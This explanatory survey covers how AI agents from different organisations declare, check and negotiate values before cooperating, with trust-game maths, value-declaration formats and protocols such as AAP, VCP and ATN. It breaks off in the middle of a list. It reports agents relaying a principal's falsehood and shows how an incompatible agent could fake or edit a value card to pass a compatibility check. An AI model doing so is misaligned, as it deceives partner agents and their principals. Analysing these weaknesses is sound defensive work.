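# How AI agents can declare, check and negotiate values before they cooperate

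## Why agents would compare values before working together

An AI agent is software that chooses and takes actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. Today it usually runs on a large language model. Agents already write code, answer customers and make purchases, and as more principals use them, agents from different organisations will deal with each other more often. Two such agents may have no shared history, so before either hands over data, money or work, it has reason to find out whether the other's values and rules of conduct are compatible with its own. Comparing values means following an explicit procedure in which each agent states what it gives weight to and which rules it keeps, and decides what to do with the other's statement.

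Meetings of this kind are still uncommon. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government that drew on consultations with companies, found two dominant patterns in mid-2026: agents that work inside one organisation, and agents that serve outsiders within tight limits. In the closest case to two business agents bargaining, Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but a person still negotiates for the supplier. Consumers' own agents have also begun to use companies' services.

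When agents come from different organisations, the main change is in who can set their rules. Inside one organisation, a single authority can set every agent's rules. On a shared platform, a contract or the platform's terms bind everyone who joins. On the open internet, nobody vouches for an unknown agent, and an organisation cannot establish another agent's identity, capability, conventions or intent in advance. Agents have to compare values before the work begins because, as Reid and colleagues point out, once data has crossed an organisational boundary, the sender cannot get it back without the other side's cooperation or a legal process, and both are slow.

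### Who it is, what it can do, what it will do

A value is something an agent gives weight to in its choices, such as confidentiality or speed. *Values in the Wild* (2025), an analysis of hundreds of thousands of conversations with the AI model Claude, also defines values by conduct. It counts any normative consideration that appears to influence a response as a value, whatever may be going on inside the model.

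A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes norms, which define the allowed actions, from a value system, which the agent uses to weigh costs, benefits and risks and determine which action it prefers. The agent can also weigh the gain from breaking a norm against the likely sanction, so it may represent a norm accurately and still break it.

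A declaration is an agent's statement to another agent of its values, norms or intended conduct. It is easier to see what a declaration could be for if we split "trust" into the three questions it tends to cover: who the other agent is, what it can do, and what it will do when its interests and its partner's diverge.

Technical work has concentrated on identity and capability. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed set of protocols for agents from different makers, lists four trust decisions that such agents need to make about each other, but none concerns what the other agent values. An agent must decide whether the other is the entity it claims to be, whether its advertised skills are genuine, whether its authority can only shrink as it passes to others, and whether its actions can later be traced.

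An agent with a verifiable identity may still exaggerate its capabilities or invent a record of past performance, as *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) points out. Even an agent whose identity and competence are both established may mislead. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents arrange meetings between a professor and students, and made one principal dishonest. The models refused direct requests to lie. But when the principal told its agent, as fact, that the other side's existing appointment was off, the agent passed on the false claim. In some runs, the receiving agent dropped the real appointment even after noting that nobody had verified the claim. Checking the sender's identity and its ability to schedule meetings would not have exposed the falsehood.

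The falsehood in that experiment came from the principal, not from any disposition of the model. The third question therefore has to cover both the model and whoever instructs it, because predicting an agent's conduct requires predicting both.

### Compatible does not mean identical

Two agents are compatible for a task when each will follow the rules the task requires, which is a much weaker condition than having the same values. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress* that human societies have always depended on conventions, norms and institutions rather than on agreement about values. For example, drivers with different destinations obey the same traffic law, and the losing party in a court case accepts the ruling because it accepts the procedure. The argument is philosophical and relies on examples, and it is unclear how far it applies to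 software, though there is some experimental support.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes an experiment in which four users each had their own agent. Every user wanted a change to some shared software merged before a release deadline, but there was not enough time for all four changes. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the value of the best feasible plan, while a single agent serving all four users achieved 92%. When every agent was told the release manager's order of priority and a lead agent dropped the last change from the queue, the teams achieved 97%. Opus 5 agents that knew the order but had no lead did about as well. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from a few scenarios, with only five runs of each for the improved teams. It is still fairly clear why the teams improved. The users' goals still conflicted, but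 the agents now had a common rule for resolving the conflict.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that being willing to delegate any decision to an agent requires near-perfect alignment. Delegating a particular decision can still be worthwhile when the agent is somewhat misaligned, if its greater competence outweighs the difference in values. An agent about to share client records should therefore care a lot about its partner's attitude to confidentiality, and very little about how the partner weighs speed against elegance.

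Agents with identical values can still fail to work together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes an experiment with two versions of the older model GPT-3.5. One was trained to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Either convention works if everyone follows it, and both versions had the same aim, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

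Coding agents with a shared task show a similar loss. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents that each built one feature did worse than a single agent that built both, and success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. The problem persists in newer models. In scheduling experiments by Chugh and colleagues, a professor's agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to find one meeting time for several honest teaching assistants' agents. It failed in every run with three or more assistants when it kept a separate memory for each conversation. When it had one memory across all conversations, and every agent's values stayed the same, it succeeded in nine runs out of ten with seven assistants.

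If agents compared only their values, they would miss a good share of the problems that arise when they work together. They would also reject many useful partners if they required those values to be identical.

### The records example

A small invented case makes the problem exact. Agent A holds its principal's client records and may give agent B access to them for joint work. B can keep the records confidential or sell them. The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are these:

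| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A declines | 0 | 0 |
| A gives access and B keeps the records confidential | 4 | 4 |
| A gives access and B sells the records | −6 | 8 |

An agent's type is the set of private facts about it that matter to the other side, in this case whether it is compatible or incompatible. A compatible B never sells, while an incompatible B sells whenever it gains more by doing so, as it does here because 8 is more than 4. Half of all Bs are compatible, and A cannot tell which kind it has met.

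Game theorists call this kind of situation a trust game. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) describes a version in which one player either walks out or trusts the other. The trusted player is always tempted to defect, which would leave the first player worse off than walking out. In the records example, by contrast, half of the Bs have no temptation to defect.

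Let *p* be the chance that B will keep the rule. If A gives access, it can expect

4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6.

Declining yields 0, so A should give access only if *p* exceeds 0.6. If A knows only the make-up of the population, *p* is 0.5 and the expected result of giving access is −1, so A declines.

The outcome is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. A would lose 1 on average by switching to giving access, and B gains nothing by changing its plans for records it never receives. Yet A and a compatible B both do worse than they could. A compatible B would have kept the rule, but it gets 0 instead of 4. If A could tell the types apart, it would admit only the compatible half and average 2 per meeting.

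That 2 is also the most that A should give up to find out, and even plain messaging can get in the way of the work. In another experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, each patient of a fully booked clinic had an agent, and the agents had to fit in urgent cases. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could message one another succeeded in 69.5% of cases, compared with 81.0% for teams without messaging, which still had the clinic's shared notes.

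The 0.6 threshold follows from a general rule. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman treated trust as a bet that is worth taking if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *L*/*G*, where *L* is the possible loss and *G* the possible gain. For A, *L*/*G* is 6/4, or 1.5, and *p*/(1 − *p*) equals 1.5 when *p* is 0.6. In one of Coleman's cases, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned a manager at the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The manager arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract. He could do so because a merchant bank collects information about people like the shipowner. According to Coleman, such information is useful because it moves the estimate of *p* well away from the threshold, where the decision could go either way.

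The benefit of comparing values depends on the stakes. If A lost only 1 from a sale of the records, the threshold would drop to 0.2. A would admit strangers without asking, and perfect knowledge of B's type would be worth just 0.5 to A. If A lost 36, the threshold would rise to 0.9, and a mildly reassuring exchange would not be enough for A to admit B.

*Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) argues that a single probability of success hides the beliefs behind it, chiefly beliefs about the other agent's competence and willingness, which call for different remedies. In the records example, a probability of 0.5 could mean that half of all Bs sell the records, or that every B intends to keep them safe but has such bad security that they leak half the time. A's calculation is the same in both cases, but an exchange of values could help only in the first;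 the second needs better engineering. The paper also allows for damage so great that an agent should refuse at any odds. The 0.6 threshold leaves this out because it assumes that A simply weighs expected gains against expected losses, which a hospital's agent might reasonably refuse to do.

The threshold applies to B's conduct, so there are two ways to get past it. A can learn more about B's type, or something can change the incentives of an incompatible B so that it also keeps the rule. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), drawing on work in political science, makes a corresponding division: rational agents fail to cooperate either because they lack information or because they cannot make credible promises. Both problems arise between A and B.

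Asking B seems the natural way to begin. An online discussion, *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents*, opens with the proposal that two agents, neither of which dominates the other, should start by sharing their values. One reply objects that an agent could send an altered version, chosen so that the resulting equilibria favour the sender. In the records example the alteration need not be subtle, since an incompatible B only has to state that it never sells. Such a statement is cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send, does not bind the sender and cannot be verified. A therefore has more to do than ask. The whole task has six steps:

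1. Decide which values and norms to declare.
2. Exchange the declarations and compare them.
3. Judge how far an unbacked declaration should move the estimate of *p*.
4. Check the declaration against evidence.
5. Negotiate terms where the values differ.
6. Bind the result, so that a breach (conduct that violates what an agent declared or agreed to) costs more than it earns.

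## Deciding what to declare

Suppose for now that B is honest and wants A to know how it will treat the client records. B can declare this in several forms, from a single word to a formula, and a manifest such as an alignment card (a file an agent publishes about itself) can hold any of them. Even a truthful declaration leaves A uncertain about something.

| Form | What B might declare | What A still cannot tell |
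|---|---|---|
| Value word | "We value confidentiality." | What counts as confidential, and what B would put ahead of it |
| Ranking | "Confidentiality comes before profit, and profit before speed." | Whether a big profit outweighs a small leak |
| Weights | "Confidentiality counts twice as much as profit." | Twice as much of what |
| Utility function | "Our payoff is our gain, minus 5 if we sell the records." | What B does when the price goes up, and what it counts as a sale |
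| Rule of conduct | "We do not pass client records to anyone outside the project." | Which exceptions B makes |
| Explicit refusal | "We will not sell these records until the clients consent, even if our principal tells us to." | How B treats the records in every other way |

A value word is short, people can read it, and it applies to cases nobody foresaw, but it is only a label. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates the label from its grounding, a function that scores each possible outcome by how far it promotes the value. When A receives a value word, it gets the label without the function.

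A ranking adds an order of priority but doesn't show how much of one value B would give up for another. Taken strictly, "confidentiality before profit" means that B would give up any amount of profit to avoid the smallest leak, which hardly any business would do. If it means only that B usually favours confidentiality, A can't tell how much profit would make B choose otherwise.

Weights supply the amounts, but they mean nothing until both sides share a scale. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver for whom efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 on efficiency (travel time) and −2.0 on sustainability (fuel). A motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The totals are:

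City: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

Motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

So the driver takes the motorway, even though it is slower and the driver cares more about efficiency. If travel time is measured in units a tenth as large, the efficiency scores become −18 and −21. With the same weights, the totals are then −38 for the city and −43.2 for the motorway, so the driver goes through the city. Other agents therefore learn very little from a declared weighting of "two to one" unless the declaration includes the units.

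A utility function fixes the scale too, because it gives a number to every outcome it covers. Treat the payoffs in the records example as B's material gain, and let *w* be how much B itself disvalues selling the records. B then compares 4 from keeping the records confidential with 8 − *w* from selling them, and it keeps them if *w* is more than 4. A declared *w* of 5 would satisfy A until some buyer offers enough to raise B's gain from a sale to 10. Selling is then worth 5 to B, and keeping is still worth 4. For any finite *w*, a large enough offer would make B prefer to sell, so a compatible B, which never sells, cannot describe itself this way.

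Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to utility functions on other grounds, because they record what an agent would choose but not why. One version of B may keep the records confidential out of regard for the clients, and another because a scandal would drive away business. Even if their utility numbers matched exactly, the two would act differently given a chance to sell the records in secret.

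A rule of conduct specifies acts instead of a trade-off. This suits A, whose decision depends on one act. The rule leaves gaps around exceptions and edge cases, such as a court order, a subcontractor, or a summary that omits the clients' names.

An explicit refusal is the narrowest form of declaration. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, included a "refrain" message in an experimental language for agents, with which the sender guarantees that it will not perform a named act until a named condition holds. A single sale would prove B's refusal false, which no single act could do to a claim like "we value confidentiality". But a refusal covers only the act it names, so B could keep its word and still lose the records through careless storage.

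When only one asset is exposed, as in the records example, a rule plus one or two refusals seems best. Value words become more useful when the work is long and open-ended and nobody can list the situations in advance.

### When one word means two things

In the discussion *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents*, Alex Ray splits the sharing of values into two steps. An agent first has to transmit its ontology, meaning the things and concepts it takes to exist. Then it can say how much it values each one.

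Suppose agent A's concept of a "client record" covers the files and everything derived from them, including statistics and any model trained on them, while agent B's concept covers only the files. Both declare, in the same words, that they never sell client records. B then sells a model that it trained on the files. B has kept its rule as it understands it, but A has suffered the loss it was trying to avoid. B might also have no concept of derived data at all. It would then be unable to assign a value to derived data, and asking for its policy on it would not produce a meaningful answer.

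Misunderstandings like this can be enough to prevent a deal. Suppose A is certain that B is sincere, but some sincere Bs use the narrow meaning and would sell derived data, which would harm A as much as selling the files. A needs *p* to be above 0.6, so it should still decline if more than 40% of sincere Bs use the narrow meaning.

Moral terms are probably more ambiguous than "record". Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal split of the workload. Two agents could therefore both promise to be fair and then disagree over the first task. The researchers' own method assumes that the agents share a grounding. The researchers think this is realistic in some fields, such as medicine, where people broadly agree on what a value like patient autonomy means.

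Language models are fairly good at recognising which value another model has in mind. In *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations*, one model described a value in the context of a particular kind of relationship, and another tried to infer the value from the text. Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral models all did this with high accuracy, though it varied with the value and the relationship. Self-enhancement (values such as power and achievement) was the hardest to recognise, especially in relationships based on communal sharing. Recognising a value is also easier than agreeing on its limits, which A and B failed to do.

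One reply to Ray doubts that agents need to share values at all, since many organisms live side by side without a common ontology. It describes the spoken part of human negotiation as mostly signalling and lies, with a little rough codifying of expected behaviour. This seems right for short dealings, and it is another reason to declare a few rules rather than a full account of one's values. But a rule can still fail because of a single noun, as the one between A and B did.

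### Values that carry their reasons

Edelman and colleagues reject both plain text and utility functions as ways to represent values, and want to give values more structure. In their example, an AI system told to "be helpful to users" is asked for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. All three fit the instruction, because it doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or integrity.

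They call their alternative thick models of value. These models restrict what counts as a value and record what justifies each value and how it connects to others. One existing method uses a language model to interview people about a hard choice and records what they attend to when they choose. The interviews covered, for example, how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first wanted it to tell her what the Bible says, and on reflection cared about whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value had not won.

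In this style, B's declaration might read: "When someone asks for client data, we consider whether the client would expect this use, because clients gave us the data for one purpose. A court order can override this, but a high price cannot." A could then infer how B would probably treat a model trained on the files, although the declaration doesn't mention models.

Agents could in theory show each other their utility functions or source code, but Edelman and colleagues think this works only for narrower kinds of agent. An agent built on a language model could instead commit itself to values. These values carry information about the outcomes it cares about and the norms it will follow in many situations, so they could support trust even in situations that no contract lists.

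Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. One of their open questions is how to prevent manipulation by agents that falsely claim principled commitments, which is a serious gap when the two agents are strangers. An incompatible B could send the paragraph about client expectations word for word, so although the extra detail helps A understand an honest B, it doesn't help A tell whether B is honest.

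### What the first agent languages tried

Designers of agent communication languages faced both difficulties, meaning and sincerity, decades ago. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from the early 1990s, gave every message a type, called a performative, such as "ask" or "tell". *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) credits this with providing the basis for patterns such as negotiation. But KQML's performatives had no formal definitions, which hindered large deployments, according to *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025). The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) then produced a successor, FIPA-ACL, which precisely defined each of its 22 performatives.

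To deal with meaning, FIPA gave messages a field that names the ontology in use. An agent that does not recognise the ontology can reply "not-understood" and add a reason, but according to the standard, the other agent may not understand the reason either (FIPA, 2002). *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) says the field "named the problem without solving it". It finds the same problem in two current protocols, A2A and MCP, which standardise the format of a message but leave the receiving model to infer what the words refer to.

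*CBCL* (2026), a newer language design, lets agents propose, query and adopt definitions as ordinary messages. In a language like this, A could send B its definition of "client record" before either declared anything about records. That would have caught the misunderstanding over derived data, if one of the agents had asked.

FIPA handled sincerity by writing it into the definitions. For agent *i* to inform agent *j* of a proposition φ, this condition must hold:

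*B*ᵢφ ∧ ¬*B*ᵢ(*Bif*ⱼφ ∨ *Uif*ⱼφ)

In words, *i* believes φ, and *i* does not believe that *j* already has an opinion, firm or tentative, on whether φ is true. A promise also takes this form, because FIPA defines "agree" as informing the other agent that one intends to do the act. On receiving the message, *j* may conclude that *i* believes φ. Under the standard, whether *j* should also believe φ depends on how much it trusts *i* to be sincere and reliable.

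Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether an independent observer could tell if an agent conforms to a definition like this. The definition sets a condition on the sender's beliefs, so testing conformance requires showing that the program believes what it sends. Wooldridge wrote a year later that nobody could run this test because nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's kind of beliefs and intentions to a program.

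The objection applies to the records example. A compatible B and an incompatible B can both inform A that they never sell. The incompatible B violates the standard because it does not believe what it sent, but the two messages are identical, so even a complete log of the traffic would not show which B had lied. FIPA's definition specifies how honest agents behave, but A doesn't know whether B is honest.

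Wooldridge's own solution replaced belief with a technical notion of knowledge that applies to any program. A program knows φ if φ is true in every situation in which its internal state would be the same as it is now. An analyst who has the code can try to prove that the program only sends what it knows. But A does not normally have B's code, and the method suits programs with explicit variables and steps, which a language model does not have in readable form. Others proposed defining a message by the public commitment it creates, which *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) calls social semantics.

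In *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that the debate over semantics had crowded out practical questions. They had a point, since *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* attributes FIPA-ACL's limited uptake to complicated ontology management and verbose encoding. But a more convenient language would still not have let A tell the two Bs apart.

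### Whether a sincere agent knows its own values

FIPA asks only that the sender believe its message, and an honest agent can believe something false about itself. Language models' reports of their values often fail to match their choices, even where they have nothing to gain from the mismatch. (Broken promises in games, where deception pays, are a different matter.)

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, for instance two drugs, that scored low, medium or high on four attributes such as efficacy and safety, and name the attribute that mattered most. They fitted a simple statistical formula to each model's choices on 400 problems, and it predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new ones. The attribute the model named had the most influence in the formula only 61.0% of the time. That figure ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano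 on software problems with little reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini on policy problems with more reasoning.

The reports were far from random. When one of the four attributes was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, models named it in well under 1% of cases. Some of the mismatch may also come from the formula, which only reconstructs how a model decides, and all of the models were small. Still, the models could only partly report the pattern their choices followed.

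Full rankings of values are even less reliable. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, then checked the resulting rankings against the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With a forced choice in every comparison, Llama-3.1-405B scored about 0.2. When the abstract questions also allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers, it scored about 0.7, because its weak preferences dropped out of the ranking. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, many models scored around zero or below, because they made too few clear choices to rank the values.

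So the size of the gap depends a good deal on how one asks. When models could answer "equal" or "depends", they did so in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, and some did so every time. An agent that has to declare a complete ranking will therefore invent much of it. B would do better to declare the two or three priorities it holds firmly and admit that the rest depends on the case. There is some reason to expect more of newer models, because the more capable models showed a smaller gap when neutral answers were allowed only in the abstract questions.

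Mahajan and colleagues tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. A few small models improved slightly, but many got worse, and the Claude models did so consistently. The researchers also cite earlier work in which this kind of prompting improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six, which is another reason to keep declarations short.

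Tests on older models gave similar results. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) found that a minor change in a prompt's format often flipped a model's choice. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), the alignment rate between stated values and actions was mostly below 0.25 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the highest rate was 0.653, for GPT-4o-mini. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compared several ways of eliciting a model's values and found that the values elicited by each correlated only weakly with what the model preferred to do.

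These tests mostly question a model on its own, while B's declaration has to hold in joint work. Tang and Yeh (2026), in *CoopValue*, tested 24 models from 8 families in 1,778 cooperative scenarios. The scenarios cover every pairwise conflict among ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as achievement, benevolence and security, across three kinds of cooperation: reciprocal, altruistic, and "coopetitive", in which the partners also compete. Tang and Yeh compared the models' preferences across these settings and concluded that anyone choosing a model for cooperative work should assess it in interactive, context-sensitive settings. B might well put confidentiality first with a partner but be laxer with a partner that is also a rival, so its declaration should name the relationship it applies to.

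A declaration may also go out of date. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) introduces a test of 56 values to measure how a shift in one agent's values spreads as agents respond to each other's outputs. If B's values can drift this way, what it declared at first contact may no longer be true a week into the project.

### Working values out from behaviour

An alternative is to derive the declaration from B's past choices. The simplest way is to treat each choice as a contest between two values. A Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating systems used in chess, gives every value a score *s*, and the chance that value 1 wins against value 2 is

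e^*s*₁ / (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂).

*brief explorations in llm value rankings* applied this to several language models, fitting the scores to 90% of each model's choices and using them to predict the rest. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4, 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that a ranking summarizes some models decently but others poorly.

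Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn what values mean as well as how much weight an agent gives them. First, experts compare pairs of action sequences and state how much better one serves a given value. A neural network learns a scoring function from these comparisons, which gives the value a concrete meaning that its name alone lacks. The method then observes an agent's behaviour and searches for the weights that would make that behaviour optimal, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. They tested the method in two simulations. In one, firefighters weigh professional practice against saving lives regardless of the consequences. In the other, drivers on part of Shanghai's road network weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

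The method assumes that agents choose rationally and that simple weights capture how they combine their values. It is also limited because many different sets of values can explain the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind will not change that. For example, if an agent always picks option *a* over *b* and *c*, an observer learns nothing about how it would choose between *b* and *c*.

The observation A lacks is likely to be the one that matters, which is how B acts when offered as much as it could get for A's records. Suppose B has turned down every past chance to sell records, and the best offer was 7. Since keeping the records was worth 4 to B, *w*, the cost B attaches to a sale, must be more than 3. But B could get 8 for A's records, and it would turn that down only if *w* were more than 4, so it may still sell them.

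## Exchanging declarations and comparing them

Even a truthful declaration is of little use to A unless it is in a form that A can compare with its own. Two protocols are commonly used to connect agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, links an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, lets agents pass tasks to one another. Neither has a standard field for values, and three proposals current in 2026 try to fill the gap.

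### What MCP and A2A carry

An MCP server publishes a list of tools that a connecting agent may use. Glama's *Mnemom*, a directory page for one such server, lists 15 tools, each with a name, a plain-language description, its inputs and its outputs. The tools also carry hints about their effects. For example, a tool that looks up an agent's rating is labeled read-only, and one that replaces a published file is labeled destructive.

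These labels are small declarations of conduct, but they describe what a tool does when it runs, not what its operator does with the information it receives. If A sent client records to an MCP server run by B, B could label a tool read-only because it doesn't alter A's data, and then sell the records.

In A2A, an agent publishes an Agent Card with its name, a description, its web address and its skills. A could learn from B's card that B summarises client files and where to send them. The card may also carry a signature, which lets A check who issued it and that nobody has changed it since.

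Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)* says that MCP has no "alignment semantics" and A2A has no value verification. Somoza's *Agent Trust Negotiation* (2026) similarly says that existing systems can establish where an agent is, who it is and how to talk to it, but not what two agents may do together. Both papers promote their own remedies, but they seem right about the standard fields. However, developers can add their own fields, and one of the proposals works this way.

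### The alignment card and its handshake

AAP, from the company Mnemom, adds an "alignment card" to an agent's A2A card. The table shows Mnemom's sample card, for a shopping assistant, beside a card that B might write in the records example.

| Part of the card | Sample shopping assistant | A possible card for B |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | A person who has delegated authority | A data-analysis firm |
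| Declared values | Principal benefit, transparency, minimal data | Confidentiality, transparency |
| Conflicts with | Deceptive marketing, hidden fees | Data resale |
| Actions it may take alone | Search, compare, recommend | Read records, summarise |
| When to ask a person | Any purchase above 100 | Any court order for the records |
| Forbidden actions | Share credentials, subscribe to services | Sell records |
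| Audit commitment | Keep a log for 90 days and answer queries about it | The same |

The card therefore combines several forms of declaration. It lists values as bare words, while its forbidden actions come close to explicit refusals. It doesn't rank or weight the values, so A can't tell which of B's values would take priority if two conflicted.

The second part of AAP is a log of decisions, which Mnemom calls a trace. In the sample entry, the shopping assistant considers two products, scores them 0.85 and 0.72, flags the second as sponsored and recommends the first. The entry also records the agent's reason, the values it applied and whether it needed to ask a person. A program then compares the entry with the card. It checks whether the action was within bounds, whether it was forbidden, whether the agent asked a person when it should have, and whether the values in the entry appear on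 the card. It also scores how similar in meaning the entry is to the card, from 0 to 1, and warns if an entry that passes the other checks scores below 0.50.

The third part is the "value coherence handshake", which happens before any joint work. A program takes both agents' cards and a description of the task, and returns a verdict (compatible or not), a score and a list of conflicts. If it finds a conflict, the agents can refer it to their principals or try to narrow the task.

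Comparing declarations is useful between honest agents. Suppose B's principal openly makes money from data and B's card lists that as a value. If A's card lists data monetisation as a conflict, a simple program can quickly find the clash before either agent sends any records.

### Deleting the awkward value

An agent that wants to pass the comparison can edit its card. A made-up scoring rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose A's card declares confidentiality, transparency and reliability, and lists data monetisation as a conflict. B gains one point for each of A's three values that it also declares, and loses one point for each value it declares that A lists as a conflict. Values that B leaves out don't affect its score. Dividing the total by three makes the highest possible score 1.

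| B's card | Matches | Conflicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, reliability, data monetisation | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Transparency, reliability | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Confidentiality, transparency, reliability | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |

All three cards could belong to the same B, which sells the records in every case. Deleting one word from the card doubles B's score, and adding another makes the score perfect. A compatible B that never sells the records gets 0.67 and ranks below the seller if its developer listed only confidentiality and transparency.

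Changing how the rule treats missing values doesn't solve the problem. If a missing value counted as a conflict, the seller would have a reason to add words instead of deleting them, which is just as easy, and the compatible B with the short card would do even worse. Any rule that uses only the cards must give identical cards the same score, and an incompatible B can always copy a compatible one's card. More elaborate formulas, or a language model acting as judge, have the same limitation if the cards are their only input.

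AAP's comparison is free software that anyone can run on two card files. If A publishes its card, B can test drafts of its own against it until one passes, without guessing what A wants to read.

Such a score is also not a probability. A needs the probability *p* that B will keep the rule to exceed 0.6. If A treated a score of 1.00 as *p* = 1, it would give the seller access and lose 6.

Mnemom is candid about this. It calls AAP "a transparency protocol, not a trust protocol" and lists five limits:

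- An agent can produce perfect traces while acting against its principal's interests.
- A verified trace is consistent with the card, but the card itself may be bad.
- The log samples decision points, so important reasoning can happen between entries.
- The handshake compares declared values and does not establish that either agent holds them or will act on them.
- Mnemom has tested AAP only on agents built on transformers, the design behind today's language models.

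The fourth is the one that matters most for strangers. *Agent Alignment Protocol*, the download page for the later version 0.4.0, repeats all five.

Mnemom also runs a hosted service that uses a newer version of the card. According to Glama, the service merges an agent's card with the policies of its team, its organisation and the platform, and reports any conflicts among them. This guards against an employee's agent declaring something its own company forbids. It doesn't help A with a company whose policy is to sell data.

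The service also publishes a trust rating for each agent, on a scale like that of bond ratings. According to *Building Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Garden), compatibility with other agents makes up only 10% of the rating, and integrity checks on the agent's reasoning make up 40%. Editing a card should therefore have a limited effect on the rating, although it could still completely change a handshake's verdict.

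### Signed constitutions that travel

The Value Context Protocol (VCP) began with a different problem, which is that people have to explain their preferences again to every new AI service and often reveal private reasons when they do. VCP's *Context that travels with you* compares the solution to a meal request on a plane ticket, where the airline learns that the passenger wants a vegetarian meal but not why.

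VCP carries three tiers of context. The constitutional tier holds the AI system's values and rules, written as a structured document called a constitution. The situational tier covers the user's current role and surroundings. The personal tier covers preferences and temporary states such as tiredness, which fade back towards neutral unless the user refreshes them. In the sample, someone learning the guitar has little time, little money and thin walls. The services receive flags for limits on time, noise and budget, plus a mark showing that private context exists.

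For two agents comparing values, the constitutional tier is the important one, and it works in three steps:

1. An issuer signs a bundle containing the constitution, its name and version, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.
2. A controlling program, the orchestrator, checks the signature and the hash before the model sees the text. Where an audit is required, it also records which bundle it accepted.
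3. The model loads the constitution and works under it.

A short code called CSM-1 summarises the profile. VCP gives the example N5+F+E, which the software rewrites as N5+E+F so that the same settings always produce the same code. This makes codes easy to compare by machine, but a few characters can't contain a whole constitution, so two documents with the same code may differ on the clause A cares about. To be sure they mean the same text, A and B would have to compare the hashes.

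VCP also has a two-message greeting, in which each side shows which protocol features it supports, and a session handoff called Torch, which carries context about a relationship into the next session. A handoff could help with a problem in Chugh and colleagues' scheduling experiments, where an agent that kept a separate memory for each conversation failed to coordinate. A new agent taking over B's side would know what had happened before. It would also inherit any false beliefs the earlier agent had formed, because the handoff doesn't test them.

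In the records example, B could show A a signed constitution that forbids selling client data. A could confirm who signed the text and that nobody had altered it, but not that B's model had loaded it or that B's principal hadn't added an instruction to ignore it. The check in the second step protects B's own operator from a tampered constitution, and it happens inside B's system, where A can't see it.

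The developers write that VCP "cannot make a service obey it", and that even a hard constraint relies on the receiving service to enforce it.

### Negotiating a scope

Agent Trust Negotiation (ATN) doesn't score values at all. Somoza proposes that two agents work out a list of permitted acts, with limits on each, and sign a record of it. The protocol uses four signed documents, which Somoza calls artifacts:

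- A capability manifest sets out what the agent is willing to do, under what conditions, and what it refuses to do.
- A delegation chain shows who authorised the agent. Each link may pass on only authority that the link above it has, and every link has an expiry date.
- A provenance attestation gives evidence of how the operator built the agent's software, which model it uses and what it is running on.
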